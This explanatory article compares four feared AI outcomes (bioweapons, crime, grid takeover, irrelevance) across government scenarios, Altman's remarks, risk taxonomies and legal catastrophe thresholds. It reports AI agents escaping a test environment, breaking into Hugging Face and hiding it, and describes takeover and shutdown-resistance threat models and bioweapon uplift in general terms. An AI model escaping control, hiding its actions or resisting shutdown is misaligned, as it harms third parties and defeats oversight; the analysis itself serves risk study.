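# Bioweapons, crime, grid takeover and irrelevance: four ways advanced AI is said to go wrong

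## Four ways AI is said to go wrong, and who names them

Four bad outcomes come up repeatedly in public discussion of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People might use AI to make biological weapons. Criminals might use it to steal and defraud on a larger scale than they can now. The electricity grid might fail because someone attacks it with AI's help or because an AI system escapes human control. Or the technology might disappoint and make little difference to anyone.

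These four come from different sources. British government planners included criminal misuse and disappointment in a set of scenarios they wrote in 2023. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, named a bioweapon, the power grid and the theft of everyone's money in a single sentence in 2025. In September 2026, people inside the AI companies issued a series of warnings about biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure that reached a mass audience.

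### Some terms

The UK government's 2023 paper *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The set of frontier models therefore changes as new models are released and older ones fall behind.

Most frontier models run on computers that their makers control, and users reach them through a website or an app. The maker can watch for abuse, block a request or close an account. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download and run the model, and the maker can't withdraw it or monitor its use.

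An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a multi-step task with little human help, whereas a simple chatbot only answers. METR, a research group that tests AI models, tracks the length of the software tasks that agents can finish alone about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives METR's figures as about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, but warns that success on software tasks does not imply the same independence in other work.

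Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses AI to cause. Researchers call AI's contribution to misuse "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with AI than with other available tools, such as a search engine. A model that only repeats information found in any library gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in a way they cannot correct or stop. It does not require anyone to intend harm.

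### The British government's scenarios

The Government Office for Science works on long-term questions for British government departments. In 2023 it set out to describe what AI might look like in 2030, so that officials could test their policies against several futures instead of one forecast.

Its staff began by picking five factors that were both highly important and highly uncertain: how capable AI would become, who would own it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how states would behave towards each other. For each factor they drew an axis between two extreme but plausible outcomes. Taking one end of each axis gives 32 possible futures. The staff checked each outcome against every other and threw out the combinations that could not plausibly occur together, which left 13. Experts then voted to choose the five scenarios they judged most diverse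 and informative.

The five winning scenarios were "Unpredictable Advanced AI", "AI Disrupts the Workforce", "AI Wild West", "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" and "AI Disappoints". Criminal misuse is a main theme of "AI Wild West", and in "AI Disappoints" AI falls short of expectations. Voters chose the scenarios for variety, so their selection is no evidence that anyone thought them likely. Officials thanked over 50 experts in the 2023 paper, and the Government Office for Science now puts the number at over 70.

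None of the scenarios is specifically about a bioweapon or a grid failure, because the office was describing whole societies, and an epidemic or a blackout could happen in several of them. The 2023 paper found too little evidence to rule out that frontier AI could threaten humanity's existence, but added that many experts thought this highly unlikely. According to the paper, such a threat would require AI systems that outpace the measures against them, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off.

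In June 2026 the office published a revised set of scenarios, produced with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing AI models. It kept the broad method but separated job losses from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different question from how AI affects employment. The split brought the uncertainties to six: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. The five new scenarios span three levels of technical progress.

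| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Progress slows and AI disrupts less than expected |
| Open Frontier | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Progress slows, but security measures struggle to contain many harms |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Labour markets adapt and the economy booms |
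| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Many workers lose their jobs and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Systems whose goals depart from their operators' pose severe risks |

"Slow Burn" is the closest successor to "AI Disappoints". "Open Frontier" partly resembles the older "AI Wild West", but open-weight models play a larger part in it.

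The Government Office for Science states that the scenarios "are not predictions", and it gives no likelihoods. It expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, or to start as one and turn into another. The scenarios also leave out any new action the British government might take in response, because their purpose is to help officials decide what to do. Some of their gloom comes from this omission.

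The office judged in its general findings that AI could cause significant harm even if its abilities don't improve dramatically. Its examples were AI-enabled cyberattacks, scientific abilities that serve both good and bad ends, systems operating outside human control, and human dependence on AI.

### Altman's three categories

On July 22, 2025, Altman spoke in Washington at a Federal Reserve conference on capital rules for large banks. Most of the conversation was about productivity, jobs and fraud, and Altman told the bankers to expect a "significant impending fraud crisis" because AI can now imitate a customer's voice. Near the end, Rob Blackwell of IntraFi, a financial company, asked what kept Altman up at night, and Altman described "three sort of scary categories".

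Altman began with misuse, in which someone hostile gets superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, before the rest of the world has a version strong enough to defend itself. The argument depends on this head start, and would need another premise if attackers and defenders had equally powerful systems. Altman's example was an adversary of the United States, and news reports have interpreted it differently. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), the adversary wants to "design a bioweapon to take down the United States power grid" and to break into the financial system and take everyone's money. As written, with no comma after "bioweapon", the bioweapon is the means of taking down the grid. Gross (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has life-altering potential*, reported it that way for the news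 service States Newsroom. Duffy, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of an AI 'fraud crisis'*, a report for CNN, treated the grid and the bioweapon as alternatives.

Duffy's version is probably what Altman meant. A pathogen does no direct damage to power lines, and a few sentences later Altman listed the models' "bio capability" and "cybersecurity capability" as two things that were both "getting quite significant". With the missing comma, his sentence gives three separate examples: an engineered disease, a blackout and theft from banks.

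The next category was loss of control, in which the AI resists being turned off. Altman called this "kind of like the sci-fi movie." He was less worried about it than about misuse, but thought it would be very grave if it happened.

Altman found the last category harder to picture. In it, the models "kind of accidentally take over the world", with no malice from anyone, because people come to rely on systems they do not understand. He used chess as an example. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a person and a machine together played better than either alone, until the machines became so strong that the human partner only made their play worse. Altman imagined a president who cannot do better than follow an AI's recommendation and cannot really understand it either. Even if each decision to defer might be right, society would still have handed over much of its power to decide. Gross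 wrote that this category concerned Altman most, but the only ranking in the Federal Reserve transcript places loss of control below misuse.

The answer did not include disappointment, which is unsurprising because Altman had told the same audience that OpenAI had many years of "almost certain progress" ahead.

### The warnings of September 2026

Fourteen months later, several warnings came close together. At the start of September, Altman told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, resigned publicly. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend),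 then gave a personal estimate that AI had a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade.

Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for companies and countries to cooperate on the pace of development. Franzen (2026) writes in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Amodei thought AI might be able to take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. Altman conceded on X that AI could go "very badly", and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, pointed back to a 2014 post that called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

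Recent events had given these statements some support. As ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reported, OpenAI had disclosed in August that its models had escaped a closed testing environment and reached the open internet. To complete the test, about 700 agents then broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, and tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed autonomous attacks by their models, which had internet access from the start. In every case, the testers had removed safeguards to find the limits of what the models could do.

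News organisations now had to explain how AI might kill people, and they grouped the possibilities differently. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* described two paths, in which people either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. It included biological weapons in both, since bad actors might build them with AI's help or a rogue system might develop them on such actors' behalf. It attributed attacks on infrastructure to the rogue system.

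ABC News gave most attention to a scenario in which AI gets better and better at training itself, until progress is too fast for anyone to follow. The resulting system evades human defences and seizes critical infrastructure, with deaths in the millions or worse. The analysts it consulted disagreed sharply about this scenario. Peter Slattery, a research scientist at MIT, gave it some credence but saw "a lot of uncertainty" about whether the self-improvement loop is feasible. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University thought the media attention to such risks was out of proportion to their likelihood.

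The Associated Press gave the longest list, in a story that also ran in Claims Journal as *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026). Its four headings were nuclear winter, bioweapons, runaway AI and an AI takeover of the internet. The bioweapons scenario drew on the research organisation RAND, which envisaged people overseeing and carrying out the attack. The internet takeover scenario included electrical grids, water and transport systems as targets that the swarm of agents Amodei described might reach.

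In the same story, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and thought they helped AI companies recruit. Some analysts complained to ABC News that the warnings tend to be vague hypotheticals. Coxon partly agreed, admitting on X that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Franzen had a different objection, and was less afraid of AI killing everyone than of people using it to oppress, hurt and kill other people.

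### Different kinds of outcome

The four dangers differ in kind. AI-assisted bioweapons and crime are both misuse, because someone intends the harm and uses AI to cause it. A grid takeover can be either misuse or loss of control. In Altman's example, a hostile state takes the grid down, which is misuse. In the chain of events that ABC News described, a system that has escaped its operators seizes the grid, which is loss of control.

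Irrelevance means that the promised benefits of AI fail to arrive. Nobody intends this outcome, so it isn't misuse, and no system escapes human control. Altman expected AI to fade from view for a different reason. At the Federal Reserve, he compared it to the transistor, which people stopped noticing because it was in almost everything they used.

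## Sorting the scenarios by cause and by size

A hostile hacker and a faulty control program could cause the same blackout, but preventing the first takes better network defences and the second better engineering. Most attempts to sort the dangers of AI therefore go by cause. Legislators and companies want their strictest rules to apply only to the worst harm, so they sort by size, in deaths and dollars. Irrelevance hardly appears in either kind of sorting.

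### Misuse, accident and structure

By 2019, people usually divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly when they mean to do harm. An accident is harm caused by an AI system behaving in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.

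Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels describe only the last step before the harm, when a person abused the technology or a system failed. Earlier steps can matter more. Their example was the European railway system before the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start the war and widen it. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called such causes structural, meaning that a technology changes people's incentives until even competent, well-meaning people make dangerous choices.

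One way to apply the distinction is to imagine changing one person's behaviour. If a less malicious user or a more careful engineer would have made the harm much less likely, misuse or accident describes the case well enough. If the danger would have stayed about the same, the cause is structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to know how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

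They also used a case that looks like a simple accident. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit, and better software would not have removed that pressure.

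The immediate cause of the Uber death was an accident, but the causes a few steps earlier were structural, so a structural cause does not rule out the other labels. Bioweapons, crime and human attacks on the grid all count as misuse in this scheme. If an escaped system seizes the grid, the closest label is accident, though the word sounds too mild, because the system's makers never intended this.

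A blackout could also have structural causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe reported a common worry that AI will help attackers in cyberspace more than defenders. States would then feel more pressure to break into each other's networks in advance and to escalate quickly in a crisis. Such a crisis might take down a grid even though every government involved believed it was defending itself.

Irrelevance doesn't fit any of these categories, because misuse, accidents and structural harm all require an AI that affects the world. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that the structural perspective could also be used to think about benefits, but they left that to others.

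### Splitting accidents in two

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses four categories. Malicious use corresponds to misuse, the AI race corresponds to structure, and accidents are divided into organisational risks and rogue AIs. The AI race covers competition that pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them. Organisational risks come from the people who build and run AI, who might leak a dangerous model, neglect safety research or suppress colleagues' concerns. The paper cites the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters as precedents. Rogue AI risks come from the system itself, which might pursue a badly chosen objective to an extreme, drift towards new goals, or seek power while appearing to be under control.

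The split is useful in practice because a remedy for one risk may not address another. Outside audits and a better safety culture can make a company less prone to accidents, but they don't solve the problem of controlling a system more intelligent than its makers. Hendrycks and colleagues regard that problem as more technical than the others.

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" discusses bioterrorism first under malicious use. The other hazards in that category are the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents, propaganda, censorship and surveillance. Ordinary crime fits less well because the paper reserves the category for large-scale devastation. A criminal who clones a voice to rob a pensioner is malicious, but the theft is too small for a survey of catastrophes. The scheme therefore sorts scenarios by size as well as by cause, although it appears to use only cause.

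A grid takeover could fall into any of the four categories. An extremist who attacks the grid is a malicious user. A state that attacks it in an automated cyberwar is part of the AI race, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that accidents in such a war could spiral out of control before humans can intervene. If a thief steals a model from a careless company and uses it to attack a power utility, the original cause is an organisational failure. If the AI takes over the grid to gain power for itself, it is a rogue AI.

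Even their chapter on malicious use contains a case with mixed causes. They imagine a research team that releases an AI system with biological skills because it could speed up research and save lives. Other teams might judge the release too dangerous, but only one team has to go ahead. If somebody then uses the system to build a weapon, a well-meant mistake will have made that deliberate act possible.

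### Three international categories and eight British ones

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Bioweapons, crime and human-led cyberattacks on the grid belong to malicious use. Malfunctions include everyday unreliability and loss of control, so an escaped system that seizes the grid is in the same category as a chatbot that gives a wrong answer.

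These categories resemble the 2019 ones, but "systemic" is narrower than "structural". Systemic risks are the effects of widespread AI on society, such as lost jobs or weakened human autonomy. The commercial pressure on Uber's engineers was a structural cause in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, but the crash would count as a malfunction in the international scheme. Irrelevance is close to the opposite of a systemic risk, because a technology that few people use can't have much effect on the labour market.

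The UK government's 2023 paper on frontier AI has a longer list. Its eight categories of future risk are:

- new capabilities for a malicious actor;
- misapplication by someone who means no harm;
- poor performance at the task a model was built for;
- unintended results when AI systems interact with each other;
- effects that arise from interaction with society, politics and the economy;
- loss of human control, after which an autonomous model takes harmful actions;
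- overreliance on AI that people cannot later undo;
- public concern that reduces the benefits people get from AI.

The longer list distinguishes more kinds of unintended blackout. An electricity company might buy an unsuitable tool, a suitable tool might make a bad forecast, or two automated systems might react to each other in ways neither designer expected. The overreliance category also covers the danger Altman found hardest to picture, in which people hand over decisions step by step. The British paper treats this as a possible route to catastrophe, in which humans give AI more control over critical systems until they depend irreversibly on machines they do not fully understand and cannot contain a failure.

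Only the British list has a category close to irrelevance, its last, and the two match only partly. That category covers underuse, in which public concern keeps people from taking up a useful technology. In the "AI Disappoints" scenario from the same paper, the technology itself falls short, so reassuring the public would not solve the problem. It still makes factual errors and struggles with tasks of several steps, many businesses lack the data systems and skills to use it well, and most people feel indifferent rather than afraid. The two problems overlap a little, since news reports of biased decisions add to the public's lack of enthusiasm and some companies hide their use of AI in case it hurts sales.

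| Scheme | Bioweapon | Crime | Grid takeover | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse or accident, possibly with structural causes | No place |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Malicious use, if the scale is large enough | Any of the four categories | No place |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Malicious use | Malicious use | Malicious use or malfunction | No place |
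| UK government | New capabilities for a malicious actor | New capabilities for a malicious actor | Malicious actor, loss of control, overreliance and others | Partly under reduced benefits |

Other researchers have used different axes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) mentions one scheme that separates dangers arising before an AI system is deployed from those arising afterwards. Another sorts them by how advanced the AI is and by who acts: a human, an AI, the two together, many agents or no agent. Sorting by who acts would suit the grid scenario, where that is the main uncertainty.

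### A hospital and a weapon

Krystal Jackson, who directs AI security work at the Institute for Security and Technology, described a harder case in September 2026. OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face to complete a test. Jackson told ABC News that "vague instructions" might prompt a swarm of agents to attack hospitals next time.

If that happened, it wouldn't be misuse in the usual sense of intentional harm, because nobody wanted a hospital attacked. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would class it as an accident, and under the international scheme it would be a malfunction. To place it in Hendrycks and colleagues' categories, we would need to know whether the fault lay with the agents' goals, the people who ran them without safeguards, or both. On the British list, it could be misapplication by someone who meant no harm, or loss of control. The British scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI"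 describes something similar. Users set agents a task, and the agents devise their own sub-goals and hijack other people's data and computing power. Most users try to avoid these side effects, but some have accidents.

Calling the outcome an accident may seem to blame the operator too little, particularly if the operator knew that earlier agents had broken into a company. This point was central to the online discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. One commenter took the post to mean that much of the danger comes from negligence, which is neither intended nor blameless and so falls between misuse and accident. Rohin Shah replied that people do blame companies for accidents with the products they release, as they blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes while still calling them accidents. He thought the word "structural", rather than "accident", suggested that no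 particular person or organisation was at fault.

Shah's reading seems to fit the hospital case better. The attack would be an accident, though the operator might still be negligent. It would be a serious malfunction if the operator noticed within minutes and shut the agents down, but a loss of control if the agents copied themselves elsewhere and kept going.

The weapon case is difficult for a different reason, which is that it could fit two categories of risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. One kind, "weapons and cyberattacks", covers people deliberately using AI as a tool for harm. Another, "dangerous capabilities", covers skills such as deception, hacking or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, an AI with the wrong goals or an unintended failure. A scenario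 belongs in the first category if the harm requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and in the second if it could come about in any of these three ways.

An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly fits both categories, as the researchers acknowledge. A person uses it, and it also has a skill that would be dangerous without that person. The catalogue they used places each documented risk in the most relevant category but does not treat the categories as mutually exclusive. An expert who worries about bioweapons might therefore reflect that worry in either rating or both. Adding the two probabilities would count some disasters twice, and neither figure is the probability of a biological attack.

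### Where "catastrophic" begins

The best-known legal threshold comes from California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers of frontier models to explain publicly how they assess catastrophic risks. The law's text, archived in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work on a model will materially contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than ..." or to more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. Either harm must come from a single incident.

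While working on the bill, legislators changed the casualty threshold from more than 100 deaths, in an early California State Assembly analysis, to the present 50 people killed or seriously injured, in a later one. The definition also affects local government, because the California Legislature's published text bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules, from 2025 onwards, on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

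As well as being large enough, the incident must be one of three kinds, which *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises as "CBRN uplift, autonomous crime, or loss of control". CBRN uplift means that the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Autonomous crime means that the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Loss of control means that the model evades the control of its developer or user. The law excludes the risk from information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, an exclusion that resembles the idea of uplift.

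Under this wording, a prosecutor in the hospital case would not need to decide whether the attack was misuse or an accident, because the test is whether a human was meaningfully overseeing the agents, regardless of intention. The consequence for the grid is odd. An attack by an AI acting on its own is of a kind the definition covers, but one in which a human hacker directs every step and uses the AI as a very good assistant probably isn't.

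New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, used a different definition. It covered "critical harm", which meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. While the bill awaited a decision, MultiState (2025) noted that New York's governor could ask for amendments and that the two states' laws might move closer together. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, and amendments in 2026 replaced critical harm with "catastrophic risk", defined in substantially the same way as in California, as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

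OpenAI sets its threshold much higher. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, is meant to prevent "severe harm", which the April 2025 version defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To choose which capabilities to track most closely, OpenAI also considers whether the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

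Saeri and colleagues set a still higher threshold for deaths. For their experts, "catastrophic" meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The next level down was "severe", with up to 1 million deaths or between $100 million and $10 billion in losses, followed by "substantial", with 1 to 99 casualties or between $1 million and $100 million in losses.

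The financial ranges leave a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion, as the researchers point out, doesn't fall into any level. They had originally started the catastrophic level at $10 billion, but when they tested the scale on six experts, they learned that some AI risks already cause more damage than that every year. They raised the catastrophic threshold to $100 billion but didn't change the level below it.

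Some researchers use "catastrophe" for far larger disasters. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting work in which it means 800 million deaths, 16 million times California's figure. Two experts could therefore agree about what AI will do and still give very different probabilities of catastrophe.

### Three events and four definitions

Three invented events show how much the choice of definition matters. The numbers are round and only for illustration.

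In the first, criminals use AI to defraud 2.5 million people over the internet in a year. The victims lose an average of $10,000 each, or $25 billion in total, and nobody dies. In the second, a cyberattack blacks out a region for four days. Twenty people die and few others are seriously injured. The blackout costs $3 billion, of which $500 million is damaged equipment and spoiled goods and the rest is lost business. In the third, someone releases a pathogen that an AI model helped to create. Sixty people die before health officials contain the outbreak at a cost of $80 million.

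The two state laws define risks rather than events, so an event "qualifies" here if a foreseeable and material risk of it would meet the law's definition.

| Event | California and New York | OpenAI | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud: $25 billion lost in a year | No, unless one incident exceeds $1 billion | Below severe harm | Between severe and catastrophic |
| Blackout: 20 deaths, $3 billion lost | Depends on human oversight and on what counts as property | Below severe harm | Severe |
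| Outbreak: 60 deaths, $80 million spent | Yes, if the model gave expert-level help | Below severe harm | Substantial |

The outbreak is the clearest case under the two states' laws. It kills 60 people in one incident, which is above the threshold of 50, and a biological weapon is among the listed causes. Those deaths would not have met New York's original threshold of 100. The developer might still object that the attackers could have found the same information elsewhere.

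How the blackout is classified depends first on who was in charge. If a human directed the attack throughout, it falls outside the listed causes, whatever it cost. If the AI acted alone, the next dispute would be over whether the losses were large enough. The total is well above $1 billion, but the damaged equipment and spoiled goods come to only half of that, and a factory's lost week of production is not obviously "damage to, or loss of, property".

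The fraud costs more than eight times as much as the blackout, but it does not qualify because it consists of millions of separate thefts. Stolen money presumably counts as lost property, and theft by deception is among the crimes that California lists. But a typical theft in this scenario is $10,000, and no single one comes near $1 billion. A prosecutor might argue that one gang's campaign against 150,000 people was a single incident worth $1.5 billion. The argument might succeed, because the definition has no rule for counting incidents. The prosecutor would still have to show that the AI ran the campaign without meaningful human oversight, and many fraudsters supervise their tools.

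Saeri and colleagues' scale reverses the order, ranking the fraud highest, although it kills nobody, and the outbreak lowest. California's thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people equate one person killed or seriously injured with $20 million. The expert survey's thresholds of $100 billion and 1 million deaths equate one death with $100,000, so financial harm reaches the top of that scale much more easily than loss of life does. These two thresholds are clearly not equivalent, and the researchers caution that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be.

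The survey also covered five years and did not limit the experts to a single incident. At $25 billion a year, fraud would cost $125 billion over that period, enough to count as "catastrophic". An expert who considered one year at a time would place the same crimes in the gap below that category. Some of the disagreement among experts about ordinary harms like fraud could arise because some counted a single year and others counted all five.

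None of the three events reaches OpenAI's threshold. The outbreak would have to kill dozens of times as many people. The fraud would have to continue for about eight years to reach even $200 billion. Because its damage is gradual, it would also fit poorly with OpenAI's concern with harm that is immediate or cannot be remedied.

### What a single-incident test leaves out

The largest omission is harm that builds up from many small events. The British "AI Wild West" scenario consists almost entirely of such harm. Criminal groups run scams with AI, thieves steal businesses' trade secrets on a large scale, and so many people fall victim to organised crime that society becomes unsettled. The authorities can't cope with the volume. All of this could happen in California without any single incident being large enough to count as catastrophic. The same gap exists for the grid. Ten unconnected blackouts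 that each destroy $600 million of property would do $6 billion of damage, but each would fall below the threshold.

Structural harm is also left out, because it seldom happens on a particular date. No one could name the incident in which a country became too dependent on AI to manage without it. Damage to privacy, civil rights or democratic norms has no agreed dollar value and may injure nobody physically. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to consider such harm, which required some very rough comparisons with deaths and dollars. Neither they nor the two states count missed benefits as harm, even if AI were to improve no one's life.

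There are still good reasons to apply the test to single incidents. Saeri and colleagues had to abandon a threshold of $10 billion because some risks were already above it. If a state set a yearly limit of $1 billion for all AI-related losses, the limit would be exceeded from the start, and "catastrophic" would no longer separate a pandemic from ordinary crime. A single incident is also easier to trace. Investigators can ask which model helped to make a particular pathogen, whereas a year of fraud involves thousands of criminals and many models, including open-weight ones whose makers cannot see how people use them. A yearly total might be a useful addition to the single-incident figure, but somebody would first have to work out how much of the fraud would have happened without AI.

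## The argument that AI makes biological weapons easier to build

People who consider an AI-assisted biological attack a serious possibility rely on five premises, although they seldom state all of them:

1. Some people want to kill very large numbers of others.
2. Lack of knowledge and skill is one of the main things that stops them.
3. AI can supply enough of the knowledge and skill they lack.
4. The remaining obstacles (obtaining materials, producing the agent, releasing it and avoiding detection) would not stop them.
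5. Defences will not improve fast enough to prevent an attack or keep it small.

Together, these premises imply that AI makes a mass-casualty biological attack more likely, but not that most attempts would succeed or that an attack is probable in any given year. Each premise can also hold for some people and not for others. AI might supply the last piece of knowledge a trained biologist needs, yet fail to get a beginner past the early steps, so much of the disagreement is about whom AI helps.

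### Amodei's case

Dario Amodei of Anthropic set out a long version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He argued that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability, which seldom occur in the same person. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. A "disturbed loner" may want to kill many people but lacks the discipline and training to do it with a disease. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the abilities of a virologist with a PhD.

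Many known terrorists were fairly well educated, which might seem to contradict this. Amodei answers that if an attack takes great skill, anyone who succeeds must be skilled, whatever most would-be killers are like.

Amodei worries less about a model that recites facts than about one that gives patient advice over weeks or months, as a technical support worker might help a customer fix a computer. He thought that models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could guide someone with a science or engineering degree, but no biology degree, through the whole process of building a biological weapon. He based this partly on Anthropic's own tests.

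By June 2026 Amodei was asking for binding rules. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had convinced him that frontier models were a real danger to computer security, and he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that biological risks "may soon follow". He proposed that qualified outsiders test the most powerful models for four dangers, including biological weapons, and that governments be able to block a model that fails.

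### Why biology comes first

Safety policies often group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Knowledge alone is not enough for any of the four, because an attacker also has to obtain materials, make the weapon and deliver it without getting caught. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, calls biological weapons potentially the most "information-bottlenecked" of the group, because many people could get the necessary materials and equipment. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, needs rare material that governments guard closely and an AI model can't supply. If lack of knowledge is a bigger obstacle to building biological weapons than the others, AI that provides the knowledge weakens the protection against them more.

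Unlike chemical weapons, some pathogens also spread from person to person and can travel far beyond the place of release. Defenders then have to organise detection, treatment and vaccination for huge numbers of people quickly, so Amodei thinks attackers have the advantage. He worries less about cyberattacks because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

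A study of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried both chemical and biological weapons, offers evidence against this argument. The study, led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, found that chemical weapons were more accessible to terrorists, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Danzig said that a suitably trained person can follow a recipe in chemistry, but that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". A chatbot can supply recipes more easily than that kind of skill.

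Danzig and Barak could both be right if the "information" that biology demands includes a good deal of practical know-how. But then the case for putting biology first rests mainly on how bad the worst attack could be, and much less on how easy AI would make it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evaluations of chemical risk have received less attention than biological ones, so researchers may also know less about chemical risk.

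### Chat models and design tools

Two kinds of AI could help a biological attacker in different ways. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes the language models behind products such as ChatGPT from biological design tools, which developers train on biological data and scientists use to design proteins or other biological material.

A chat model can explain difficult science to a non-specialist, help with planning and suggest why an experiment went wrong. Unlike a search engine, it can also point out something the user didn't know to ask about. Sandbrink therefore expected chat models mainly to increase the number of people who could misuse biology. Biological design tools require more expertise, but could let skilled people make something worse than any natural pathogen.

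| | Without chat models | With chat models |
|---|---|---|
| **Without design tools** | Only a few people can cause large-scale harm | More people can do what those few can do now |
| **With design tools** | The few can cause greater harm than before | More people can cause that greater harm |

Governments might be among those few. The United States never included the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s in its war plans, because the weapons did not keep for long and might have harmed its own troops. Sandbrink suggested that states might find such weapons more attractive if AI made their effects more predictable. He thought terrorism with a specially designed pathogen was unlikely, since few people want to do it and the design work would still take skill, time and money. In 2023 he described the risks from both sorts of AI as largely speculative.

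Sandbrink wrote that design tools could produce only proteins with fairly simple, single functions, but the tools have improved since. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that by September 2026 researchers had used such tools to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked in the laboratory. No published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with experiments to confirm the result. A new genetic sequence isn't necessarily dangerous, and Chan and colleagues treat building a working organism and building a harmful one as separate achievements.

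The makers of chat models can train them to refuse dangerous requests, but many design tools are freely available. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The surveyors examined 57 leading tools closely and found that 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The distinction between chat models and design tools is also becoming less clear, because agents built on chat models can now operate specialised tools for their users, which moves the world towards the bottom right of the table.

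### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of whether a lack of skill is what stops people from building biological weapons. The cult, led by Shoko Asahara, tried in the 1990s to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin. It had money, dedicated staff and strong motivation, but failed to cause mass casualties with biological weapons. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concluded that a deadly biological attack may be far harder to carry out than people had often claimed. The cult did make sarin, a nerve agent, which it released in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The subway attack killed 14 people.

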